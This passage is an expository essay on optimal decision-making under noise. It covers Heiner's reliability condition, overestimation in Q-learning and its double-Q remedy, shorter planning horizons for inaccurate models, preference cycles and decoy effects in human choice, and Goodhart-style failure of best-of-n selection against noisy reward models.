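Suppose the hiring firm always hires the most experienced applicant, who is the right choice for 90 percent of posts. A consultant offers to flag, for free, the posts where someone else would do better. The consultant flags 80 percent of those posts (hits) but also 10 percent of the others (false alarms). A correct switch gains the firm as much as a mistaken switch loses.

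Out of 100 posts, the usual choice is wrong for 10 and right for 90. The consultant flags 8 of the 10 and 9 of the 90. Following every flag would therefore improve 8 choices and make 9 worse, so the firm should ignore the consultant.

The economist Ronald Heiner turned this reasoning into a general condition in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (Heiner, 1983). Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, derives it from expected gains and losses. If p is how often responding is right, a policy of responding to the signal changes the average result by

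p × hit rate × gain − (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × loss

This is positive, and the signal worth responding to, only if

hit rate / false-alarm rate > (loss / gain) × (1 − p) / p

Heiner calls the left side the reliability ratio and the right side the tolerance limit. For the consultant, the ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the limit is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the usual choice were wrong for 20 percent of posts, the limit would fall to 4 and the consultant would be worth following. A firm that estimated these rates from 100 past cases couldn't be sure whether to follow the consultant, because one more hit or one fewer false alarm would have raised the ratio to 9.

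### Does uncertainty make behaviour more rule-bound?

Heiner inferred that people do better with a smaller repertoire of actions when their environment is more volatile. Volatility makes them worse at telling when an action is appropriate, so fewer actions are reliable enough to be worth using. Their behaviour therefore becomes more predictable, contrary to the more common view that habits form in stable surroundings.

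Langlois and Miceli (1991), in *Uncertainty, Flexibility, and the Origin of Predictable Behavior*, show that both views can be right. Their agent has two specialized actions, each of which works in only one of two possible states of the world, and a general action that works moderately well in both. Suppose a specialized action pays 3 in its own state and 0 in the other, and the general action always pays 2. The average earnings are then:

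| Frequency of the more common state | How often the agent reads the state correctly | Always the same specialized action | Responding to the state | Always the general action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A fixed rule is best in the top row because the world is predictable, and in the bottom row because the agent reads the world badly. From the top row to the second, uncertainty increases but the agent's reliability stays the same, and the best behaviour becomes less tied to a fixed rule. Heiner's conclusion therefore depends on reliability falling fast enough as uncertainty grows. Langlois and Miceli show that if reliability falls more slowly, an agent may switch from responding to signals to following a fixed rule, and then back to responding.

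In *On the optimality of coarse behavior rules*, Bookstaber and Langsam (1985) show that an animal's optimal response to a particular kind of uncertainty can be a rule so coarse that the animal fails to adapt even to predictable changes. They use this result to explain why foraging animals often do worse than optimality models predict.

One could object that Heiner's condition is itself an optimization, because it compares expected gains with expected losses. After a flag, the probability that the usual choice is wrong is 8/17, or 47 percent, so with equal stakes a maximizer that accounts for noise would also keep the usual choice. The free flags harm only a firm that acts on every one. They neither help nor harm this maximizer, so Good's theorem still holds.

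The maximizer can do better than ignoring the consultant if the flags come with a degree of confidence. Suppose the consultant scores every case and flags those above a cut-off, and the scores for the two kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the cut-off until the false-alarm rate falls to 2 percent would leave a hit rate of about 53 percent. The reliability ratio would be about 26, and following the flags would produce 5.3 improvements and 1.8 mistakes per 100 posts.

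Heiner's argument can still explain why simple rules exist, because it doesn't require the agent to do the optimization. Langlois notes that the explanation relies on selection, in which agents who respond to too many signals do worse and either disappear or imitate their more successful rivals. He adds that the usual cautions about selection explanations apply.

### A maximum at every step

Choices often come in sequences, where the value of an action depends on what the chooser does later. Q-learning is a method for learning such values by trial and error. For every action in every situation, the program keeps an estimate of the total future reward. It multiplies a reward by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. After taking an action, the program moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards

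reward + γ × highest estimate in the next situation

The highest estimate tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, and Q-learning passes the overestimate back to the previous situation, where it inflates the next maximum.

Suppose every situation offers ten equally good actions, and each estimate has independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten such estimates is too high by 1.54 on average. If the estimates are already too high by b, the new target is too high by γ × (b + 1.54). The excess stops growing when this equals b, which gives

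b = 1.54 × γ / (1 − γ)

With the same noise, the steady overestimate is about 1.5 at a discount of 0.5, 13.9 at 0.9, and 152 at 0.99.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette to show how Q-learning can overvalue actions. The player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave the table for a payoff of $0. With a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 rounds of updating every action. A learning rate that declined more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, which is still far too high.

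### Uniform and uneven overestimates

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, point out that if all action values are too high by the same amount, their ranking stays the same and the choices needn't get worse. In roulette, the overestimate was almost the same for every bet, so it barely affected the choice between them. But walking away ends the game, so no later maximum inflates its value, and a program that chose actions by these values would keep playing forever.

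Some options can be overestimated more than others even if every estimate is equally noisy. Suppose the left door leads to a room with one action, worth 10, and the right door leads to a room with ten actions, each worth 9. With a discount of 0.9, the left door is worth 9 and the right door 8.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate in the right-hand room averages 10.54. The right door then seems to be worth about 9.5, so the program tends to choose it. Equal noise did no avoidable harm in a single choice between similar options, but it does here because the doors lead to different numbers of actions.

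Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much error Q-learning can tolerate. They assumed that the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and that each estimate can be off by up to a fixed amount in either direction. The true values should rise with each step towards the goal. A discount factor near 1 makes neighbouring values almost equal, so a small overestimate can reverse their order. A low discount factor makes values far from the goal almost zero, so a small overestimate can reverse their order too.

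In the worst case considered, with five actions and errors of up to 0.1, a program can learn a five-step path only if the discount is between about 0.52 and 0.91. A seven-step path requires a discount between 0.82 and 0.85, and no discount works for eight steps.

In another simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The most successful version failed completely with a discount factor of 0.98, the highest tested. In one of the less successful versions, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the robot could never earn more than 1.

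### Separating the choice from the estimate

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and updates them from different experiences. To update one set, the program uses it to pick the best next action but takes that action's value from the other set. If an action ranked highest by luck, the other set is unlikely to contain the same error. In the two-door example, the right door's value would average the correct 8.1.

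The method can also underestimate the value of the best action, because the program may sometimes pick a worse action, which lowers the average value of its picks. In the roulette experiment, this did little harm, and the estimates approached the true values much faster than with ordinary Q-learning.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the idea to DQN, a program that combines Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari video games. DQN overestimated its future rewards in all 49 games they tested. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Their version, Double DQN, raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 percent, where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. In Asterix, the score rose from 70 to 180 percent, but in Centipede it fell from 63 to 21 percent. DQN had already played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its rewards.

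Double DQN uses an older copy of the same network for its second set of estimates, so the two sets still share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of estimates that share most of one network, which reduced the overestimate in 42 games and improved performance in 47, with a typical score 31 percent higher than Double DQN's. Two completely separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true values, but raised the score by only 23 percent. Performance was much worse when each of those networks had its own store of experiences. As with data splitting in a single choice, a less biased estimate doesn't guarantee a better decision.

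### Shorter horizons for inaccurate models

Another remedy is to plan fewer steps ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can improve decisions even when there is no need to save computing time.

In one study, a planner learns a model of its environment from data and then finds the best policy for that model. It can plan with a lower discount factor than the one used to score it. A discount factor γ corresponds to a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means looking about 100 steps ahead and 0.5 means two.

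With a discount factor of zero, the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. If it has the correct rewards, errors in its predictions of what happens next can't affect its choice. As the discount factor rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of predictions. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number of such policies rises from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible. A planner with little data can then select a policy that looks good only because of errors in its model, much as a tenth-degree polynomial fits the noise in a small sample.

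Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the value lost, which is the sum of two parts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true discount is 0.99, the loss from looking less far ahead is at most

(0.99 − γ) / [0.01 × (1 − γ)]

When policies are judged at a discount factor of 0.99 but planned with a smaller one, γ, the upper bound on the loss is the sum of two parts. The first part comes from planning over a shorter horizon and falls to zero as γ approaches 0.99. The second comes from errors in the model. It grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with the number of candidate policies, and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 25. The sum suggests that an intermediate horizon is best, and that the best horizon gets longer with more data. But the bound is very loose. At γ = 0.6, the first part alone allows a loss of 97.5, when no policy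 can earn more than 100.

The experiments are therefore more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions). They built a model from each data set, planned with discounts from 0 to 0.99, and scored each policy in the true environment with a discount of 0.99. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly three steps, compared with 100 for a discount of 0.99.

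A planner can often find a good horizon from the data it has. Jiang and colleagues did this by cross-validation, building one model from part of the data and testing the resulting policies in a model built from the rest. The loss was close to that of the best fixed discount at every sample size. However, a model built from little data can make the environment look more predictable than it is, which biases the test.

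Another of their experiments used an exact model of a problem too large to solve completely. The planner simulated a limited number of possible futures and chose the action that did best in them. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, the planner earned the most when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and that number rose with more simulations. Looking too far ahead can therefore hurt even when the model is perfect, because estimates from a limited number of simulations are noisy.

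Later work extends the theory. *POMRL* (2022) also finds that the best planning horizon lengthens with more data, and examines how prior knowledge of the environment affects that horizon. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) derives limits on the loss for agents that can't observe the full state of their environment.

All of this concerns a naive maximizer, a planner that treats its model as correct. A noise-aware planner would average each policy's results over every model that might be true, weighted by that model's probability. If those probabilities were right and it could do the full calculation, it would have no reason to shorten its horizon, because it would already be maximizing its expected score. But that calculation is usually far too large to do. A shorter horizon is a substitute that takes little computation, works much like shrinkage, and requires choosing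 only one number.

### Planning with learned models

Researchers now train neural networks, known as world models, to predict the results of a robot's or game character's actions. Each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction, so small errors compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may also exploit the model's errors, choosing plans that look excellent only because the model is wrong about them. This is the optimizer's curse applied to whole plans. (Language models' errors also tend to become less consistent when they reason for longer, though harder problems may explain part of that.)

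A test in *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead, without changing the trained model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 percent lower than at the system's normal setting, and planning took more than three times as long. The planner observed the real environment after every step, so it never had to carry out a long plan without new observations.

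A model that predicts the next step more accurately can still be unreliable for planning many steps ahead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of one world model whose one-step errors differ by a factor of seven. More accurate versions planned better towards nearby goals, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions when the goals were distant.

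Long-range planning can also fail because the planner scores imagined states with a poor measure of progress, a problem unrelated to compounding errors. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), one such planner's success rate fell from 94 percent for goals 25 steps away to 26 percent for goals 100 steps away. With a learned measure of how easily it could reach the goal, it succeeded 98 percent of the time at both distances, so shortening the horizon would have been the wrong fix. However, the learned measure needs an accurate model. With a model whose predictions drifted further from realistic states, it achieved only 34 percent success, compared with 70 percent for a simpler measure based on position.

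A planner can also take fewer, larger steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) combines a model that predicts short steps with one that predicts long steps. The short-step model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but beyond about 1.5 seconds, a single long step was more accurate than a chain of short ones. The planner can therefore use long steps for the overall route and short steps for the details.

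Too short a horizon can make an agent undervalue gathering information, because the benefit comes later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values information. With a discount factor of 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a task of finding the best of several options. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two agents behaved identically on both tasks, and on the second they made only about two observations before choosing.

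## Why can the best choice under noise look inconsistent?

Some heuristic policies always choose consistently. Any rule that gives each option a fixed score and picks the highest is transitive. If Anna scores higher than Ben and Ben scores higher than Cara, then Anna scores higher than Cara, so the rule picks Anna over Cara. Regression with fixed weights is one such rule.

Take-the-best also chooses consistently if every cue is yes-or-no and the ranking of the cues stays the same. With three cues, it chooses exactly like a sum in which the first cue is worth 4 points, the second 2 and the third 1, because the points for the lower cues always add up to less than the points for a higher one. Tallying yes-or-no cues is a sum with one point per cue. A firm that re-estimated its cue ranking from a new sample before every decision could still contradict itself, but because of estimation error,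 not the rule.

### Two rules that go round in circles

Consistency is harder to guarantee when cues have more than two levels. Suppose the hiring firm scores three applicants on three equally important attributes:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 50 | 60 | 150 |
| Ben | 60 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Cara | 50 | 60 | 40 | 150 |

Adding up the scores gives a three-way tie. But suppose the firm compares two applicants at a time and picks whoever wins on more attributes. Anna beats Ben on motivation and experience, Ben beats Cara on intelligence and experience, and Cara beats Anna on intelligence and motivation. The firm therefore prefers Anna to Ben, Ben to Cara and Cara to Anna. The cycle arises because a win by 10 points counts as much as a win by 20. With yes-or-no cues, all wins are the same size, so counting them gives the same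 result as adding up the scores.

The psychologist Amos Tversky described another intransitive rule in 1969. The chooser compares options on the most important attribute, but moves on to the next if the difference is too small to matter. Such a threshold makes sense when scores are noisy, because a small difference between them may be measurement noise. Suppose the firm looks at intelligence first, then motivation, then experience, and treats any gap of 10 points or less as a tie. Ben beats Anna on intelligence by 20 points. Ben and Cara tie on intelligence, but Cara wins on motivation. Cara and Anna tie on both, but Anna wins on experience. The same three applicants form a cycle again, but in the opposite direction.

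### Damping the weaker score

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied a rule that lies between adding up scores and counting wins. They call it selective integration. The chooser goes through the attributes one at a time and keeps a running total for each option. On each attribute, the higher score counts in full, but the lower score is multiplied by

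1 − w

where w is between 0 and 1. If w is 0, this is ordinary adding up.

If w is 0.5, Anna's 40 on intelligence counts as 20 against Ben's 60. Her scores on the other two attributes count in full while Ben's are halved, so she wins by 130 to 105. Ben beats Cara by the same margin, and Cara beats Anna by the same margin. Anna scores 130 against Ben and 105 against Cara, so no fixed score can describe her.

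Whether damping, which discards half of every losing score, helps depends on where the noise enters. Early noise, such as measurement noise, changes the scores before the chooser compares them. Late noise arises inside the computation and disturbs the running totals. Damping protects against late noise because it widens the winner's lead by w times the losing score, where w is the fraction discarded, and a larger lead is harder for noise to reverse.

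Suppose Ben scores 50 on all three attributes and Anna is better by 15 points in total. Late noise changes the gap between their totals by a typical 30 points, following a bell curve. The chance of correctly choosing Anna depends on how her scores are spread:

| Anna's scores | Gap, w = 0 | Gap, w = 0.5 | Correct, w = 0 | Correct, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 65, 45 | 15 | 42.5 | 69% | 92% |
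| 75, 45, 45 | 15 | −5 | 69% | 43% |

Damping helps in the top row, where the better applicant wins on most attributes, and hurts in the bottom row, where she leads because of one high score. If three quarters of the firm's decisions are like the top row, damping raises its accuracy from 69 to 80 percent. Without late noise, adding up the scores would always pick the better applicant, while damping would do so only 75 percent of the time.

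Tsetsos and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the two options' scores averaged 100 and 95. Without late noise, the best w was zero. It rose as late noise increased, because the better option usually wins more often and damping widens its lead. More early noise brought the best w back towards zero by making the number of wins a poorer guide to which option is better.

However, the chooser could also protect the gap by amplifying all the scores equally before the late noise enters. In the example, doubling every score would double the gap to 30 and give 84 percent accuracy in both rows, which is better than damping and creates no cycles. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that strong enough amplification could outperform their rule, but assume that a brain has too little computation and energy for it. Selective integration is therefore the best policy only for a chooser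 that can't make its signals stronger.

### Cycles in human choices

Random fluctuations in a person's valuations can produce a preference cycle by chance, and Glimcher (2022) distinguishes this random inconsistency from structured inconsistency. To find a structured cycle, researchers have to offer the same pairs many times and measure how often the person chooses each option.

The usual test is weak stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses Anna over Ben at least half the time, and Ben over Cara at least half the time, they should choose Anna over Cara at least half the time. The stricter test asks whether the choices could come from a person who has a consistent ranking on every trial, but not always the same one. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so such a person's choices must satisfy

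P(Anna over Ben) + P(Ben over Cara) + P(Cara over Anna) ≤ 2

This is one form of the triangle inequality. A person can fail the first test and pass this one, for example by choosing in the direction of the cycle 60 percent of the time for each pair. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that the reverse is also possible.

Careful testing fails to confirm many reported preference cycles. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's 1969 data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still missing.

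In the first experiment by Tsetsos and colleagues, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars, side by side, and tried to choose the one with the higher average. The researchers described the bars as the scores of two job candidates. Some trials used streams with equal averages, arranged in a cycle like the one in the table of applicants. In 61, 63 and 62 percent of trials for the three pairs, people chose the stream that had the higher bar more often. This tendency was statistically significant in 17 of the 28 individuals.

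Selective integration also predicts a preference for streams with more variable bars, because it counts high bars in full and damps low ones. Counting wins does not predict this preference. Accuracy was 23 percentage points higher when the better stream was the more variable one than when it was the less variable one.

In two further experiments, the effect was about as strong when the bars appeared more slowly, and stronger with 12 pairs of bars than with 6. If people had ignored losing scores because they lacked time or information, more of either should have weakened the effect.

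A fourth experiment tested individuals more rigorously. Each of 21 people judged one set of three candidates on intelligence, motivation and experience, and saw each pair 162 times. Eleven significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three failed the stricter test.

This difference arises partly because the stricter test can miss real cycles. If someone followed the cycle on 30 percent of trials and guessed on the rest, they would choose the cyclic winner 65 percent of the time. The three probabilities would add up to 1.95, so the person would pass the test. Tsetsos and colleagues object to the test for a similar reason. But the average choice probabilities in the first experiment add up to only 1.86, so a mixture of consistent rankings could also have produced them.

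Critics also questioned the weaker test. Davis-Stober and colleagues argued that the violations came from combining different types of trial, and that people might be valuing each option independently of its rival. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues rejected this analysis as misleading in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (2016). *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model within a Fechnerian and random utility* (2017) showed how to interpret selective integration within random utility theory, and worked out how the model relates to both tests. In random utility theory, a chooser maximizes a utility that varies randomly from one choice to the next. The cycles are therefore more compatible with utility theory than they first appear, though they still conflict with one fixed ranking plus ordinary random error.

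Differences between people suggest that damping is an adaptation to noise. In all four experiments, people with more late noise also damped the losing scores more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. Tsetsos and colleagues estimated both quantities from the same choices, which could create a false correlation, but they found almost none when they applied the method to simulated data. A later study, *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, also concluded that damping adapts to decision noise.

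### What a decoy reveals

Adding an option that nobody wants can change people's choice between the others. In an experiment by Wedell, people chose between an 83 percent chance of $12 and a 67 percent chance of $15, which are worth about $10 each on average. They were also offered a third gamble, such as a 78 percent chance of $10, which has a lower chance and a smaller prize than the first gamble but a higher chance than the second. Such a decoy tends to make people more likely to choose the gamble that is better in both respects, which here is the first. Replacing the decoy with a 62 percent chance of $13 favours the second gamble, which is better than the new decoy in both respects. About 20 percent of choices reversed in this way.

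Contextual preference reversals violate independence of irrelevant options, and psychologists long treated them as evidence that people don't maximize value. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren et al., 2016) argues that a maximizer with noisy estimates should show the same reversals.

Suppose the hiring firm knows nothing about three applicants except that Ben is better than Cara. Of the six rankings that were equally likely before the comparison, three put Ben above Cara, and two of those three also put Ben above Anna. The probability that Ben is better than Anna therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, Ben's expected ability is now 55.6 and Anna's is still 50. If the firm ignored the comparison and tossed a coin between Anna and Ben, the expected ability of its hire would be 52.8.

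A comparison with a third candidate can also reverse the ranking of two who were tested. Suppose Anna scores 64 and Ben 60 on a test with a typical error of 10 points. Corrected for noise, their estimates are 57 and 55, so a firm that picks the highest corrected estimate hires Anna. Then Cara applies without having taken the test, and a manager who has worked with both her and Ben knows that Ben is better. Bayes' rule raises Ben's estimate to 57.3, lowers Cara's to about 45 and leaves Anna's at 57, so the firm now hires Ben.

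The firm picked the applicant with the highest expected ability both times, but it had different information the second time. An observer who saw only the choices would wrongly conclude that Cara's application had reversed the firm's preference between Anna and Ben.

The agent in Howes and colleagues' model calculates each gamble's expected value with some error, and also compares the probabilities and prizes directly to see which are higher. It then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of observation. When the calculations were exact, this agent earned the same as one that relied on calculation alone, and decoys never swayed it. As the calculations became noisier, its earnings fell less than the other agent's, but decoys swayed it more often.

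The model also matched the lack of reversal in a control condition of Wedell's experiments, where both main gambles offered a larger prize than the decoy. It can explain why decoys have less influence when people have to hurry, if hurrying makes the direct comparisons less reliable. An account based on laziness would more naturally predict that decoys have more influence when people hurry.

The model does less well with options that people can see but not choose. If Ben is worse than someone who has just withdrawn, the estimate of Ben should fall. One study of gambles found an effect in this direction. In a study of consumer products with 262 participants, only 27 consistently behaved as the model predicts, 79 consistently did the reverse, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

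The inference also depends on how the decoy was chosen. Howes and colleagues draw all the options at random from the same environment. If a recruiter deliberately shortlisted someone worse than Ben, learning that Ben is better than that person would leave his chance of being better than Anna at 1/2. A shop that adds an overpriced model to help sell a slightly cheaper one exploits a habit that works well when nobody has arranged the options.

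Earlier decoy experiments couldn't show whether the reversals made people worse off, because the main options were about equally valuable. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) varied the difference between the options, using gambles with expected values between 8 and 17 points. When the options differed by 3 points, decoys still led some people to choose the one with the lower expected value. At differences of 6 and 9 points, the effect was no longer statistically significant on average. This is roughly what one would expect if people treat the decoy as weak evidence and give it less weight when the main difference is clear. Farmer and colleagues also mention doubts about how general the effect is, since other researchers failed to produce it with pictures of products or pie charts of gambles.

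### Distorted values and probabilities

Noise can also affect how much weight a good chooser gives to prizes and probabilities. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so it is inconsistent to choose the $3,000 in the first and the $4,000 in the second. Prospect theory, a leading account of such choices, explains them as the result of people valuing extra money less as the amount grows, giving small probabilities too much weight, and giving large ones too little.

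In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between gambles that each offered one prize or nothing. They asked which distortions of prize and probability would earn the agent the most if noise disturbed its final comparison. The best policy without noise was to multiply the true prize by the true probability, but with noise it was to compress both, roughly by raising each to a power below 1.

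Suppose prizes are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the agent takes the square root of each prize and each probability, so that it compares the square roots of expected values. Suppose also that the noise in the comparison follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. For gambles worth 0.04 and 0.06, taking square roots widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.045 and raises the chance of a correct choice from 66 to 82 percent. For gambles worth 0.8 and 0.9, it narrows the gap from 0.1 to 0.054 and lowers the chance from 98 to 86 percent. The agent gains overall if low-value gambles are much more common. If prizes and probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 60 percent of gambles are worth less than 0.25 and only 2 percent are worth more than 0.8.

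This distortion doesn't by itself make preferences incoherent. For gambles with a single prize, ranking by

prize^a × probability^b

gives the same order as ranking by probability × prize^(a/b), which is an ordinary expected utility. If the two powers are equal, the order is the same as for expected value. Dividing both probabilities by four can't reverse the ranking either, so compression can't explain the $3,000 example.

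Juechems and colleagues obtained the probability distortion that prospect theory describes only by assuming that people also dislike uncertainty. They multiplied expected value by one minus the entropy of the gamble, a measure of how unpredictable its outcome is. This objective produces the reversal even without noise. In the first pair, it values the $3,000 option at 3,000 and the $4,000 option at about 1,600. In the second pair, it values them at about 330 and 400. In this account, the inconsistency comes from the objective, and noise only determines the best way to pursue it.

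Their experiments support the distinction. One group of participants received the outcome of the gamble they chose, and another received its expected value and so faced no risk. Prospect theory best described the first group's choices, and compression of both quantities best described the second group's. Even the second group undervalued large prizes, which is usually explained as risk avoidance.

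Other models derive the overweighting of small probabilities directly from noise. *Perceiving Prospects Properly* (Steiner and Stewart, 2016) shows that noisy perception produces an effect like the optimizer's curse. The best way of perceiving gambles corrects for this by overweighting improbable events and underweighting probable ones. *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) also finds that a chooser with noisy perception should give disproportionate attention to improbable events, but its best encoding of rewards is S-shaped, whereas the best encoding in Juechems and colleagues' model is compressive throughout. The best distortion therefore depends on what a model assumes about the noise.

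Some systematic errors are only by-products of noise. In Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, a person estimates how probable an event is by counting past cases in memory, but misreads each one with probability d. The average estimate is

p + d − 2dp

where p is the true share. If d is 10 percent, an event with a probability of 5 percent seems to have one of 14 percent, and 95 percent becomes 86. Four mutually exclusive events with a probability of 25 percent each get estimates of 30 percent, which add up to 120.

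These estimates break the laws of probability even though the person only counts. The errors cancel in some combinations. For two events, the separate estimates should have the same sum as the estimates for "both" and "either", because each sum contains the same error twice. In two experiments, people's average estimates came very close to this equality. Unlike damping or attention to decoys, the bias doesn't help the person. Someone who knew d could remove the bias by subtracting d from the estimate and dividing the result by 1 − 2d.

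### Options that may come back

Seemingly irrational choices can also be best for an animal that perceives its options perfectly. Howes and colleagues cite a 2014 foraging model by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston in which an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain violates both transitivity and independence of irrelevant options. This happens because the food the animal sees now affects what it can expect to find later, so a source it doesn't choose can still affect its choice.

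Suppose an animal has to eat something by tomorrow to survive. It can take one unit of food now, or try for a source that yields three units half the time and nothing otherwise. Both will be gone tomorrow. If there is no other food, it should take the safe unit. Now add a poor source that yields half a unit, enough to survive, and will still be there tomorrow. The animal can try for the three units today and fall back on the poor source if it fails. The animal never prefers the poor source to either of the others, but adding that source reverses the best choice between them.

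Describing the options more fully can restore consistency. "Three units or nothing, with a meal tomorrow if it fails" is a different gamble from "three units or nothing", and "Ben, who is known to be better than Cara" is a better prospect than Ben alone. In both cases the chooser is a coherent maximizer once an observer accounts for what it knows and what will happen next. But if every change of context counted as a new option, no behaviour could be inconsistent, so the redescription has to refer to something that affects the outcome.

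Selective integration fails that condition. Anna's scores and prospects as an employee are the same whether she is competing with Ben or Cara, so differences in information or future opportunities can't explain the cycle. The cycle does no harm when the three applicants are equally good, unless someone charges for each swap. But the same rule sometimes picks the worse applicant when the better one wins on fewer attributes. If a chooser can't reduce or outweigh its late noise, the rule can still be its best available policy because it leads to fewer mistakes overall, even though the resulting choices between the applicants break the axioms.

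There is less reason for this kind of inconsistency as computation becomes more precise. Without late noise, the best amount of damping is zero, and with exact calculations, a decoy provides no useful information. Even with exact calculations, though, a foraging animal would still have reason to consider what it can eat tomorrow.

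## What happens when a noisy proxy is optimized hard?

Developers of language models often have a model write n answers and keep the one that scores highest on a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. This is called best-of-n selection. The score is a proxy for how good an answer is, and taking the highest score at face value is naive maximization. Because n can run into the thousands, the result depends on what produces the very highest scores.

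According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. The law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Researchers have since worked out mathematically when a measure fails in this way.

### The best of n answers

Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the highest score among 100 answers averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Half of the score's variance comes from true value, so the winning answer's true value averages half its score, or 1.77. That is well below the score, but a random answer's true value averages 0, and comparing more answers would raise the winner's true value further.

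The reward model might also have a rare flaw. In one answer in 1,000, whatever the answer's true value, it would badly misjudge something and add at least 100 points to the score. The chance that this bonus exceeds a given size falls by a factor of four each time that size doubles.

| Answers compared | Winner's score, bell-curve error | Winner's true value, bell-curve error | Winner's true value, with rare bonuses |
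|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 answers, the chance that at least one has a bonus is 10 percent. With 1,000 it is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 percent. The bonuses differ so much in size that true value has almost no influence on which flawed answer wins, so the winner is no better than a random answer. The best number of answers is between 100 and 200.

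### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for errors that are independent of true value. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the options that score above a threshold become no better than average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those options grows without limit.

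This happens because a high score can come from high value or from a large error. If two answers both score 100, but one is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, the first has an error of 99 and the second an error of 101. The score is evidence of value only if the smaller error is much more probable than the larger one. The table shows how many times more probable the smaller error is under a bell curve, an exponential tail, and a heavy tail like that of the bonuses, where probability density is inversely proportional to the cube of the error's size.

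| Score | Bell curve | Exponential tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 485 million | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 7.4 | 1.06 |

When measurement error follows a bell curve, a higher score is stronger evidence of value, but when the error has a heavy tail, an extreme score is almost no evidence of value. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the consequences when true value lies between fixed limits. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's expected true value approaches the maximum under bell-curve error, levels off above the average under an exponential tail, and falls back to the average under a heavy tail.

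### When the error depends on the value

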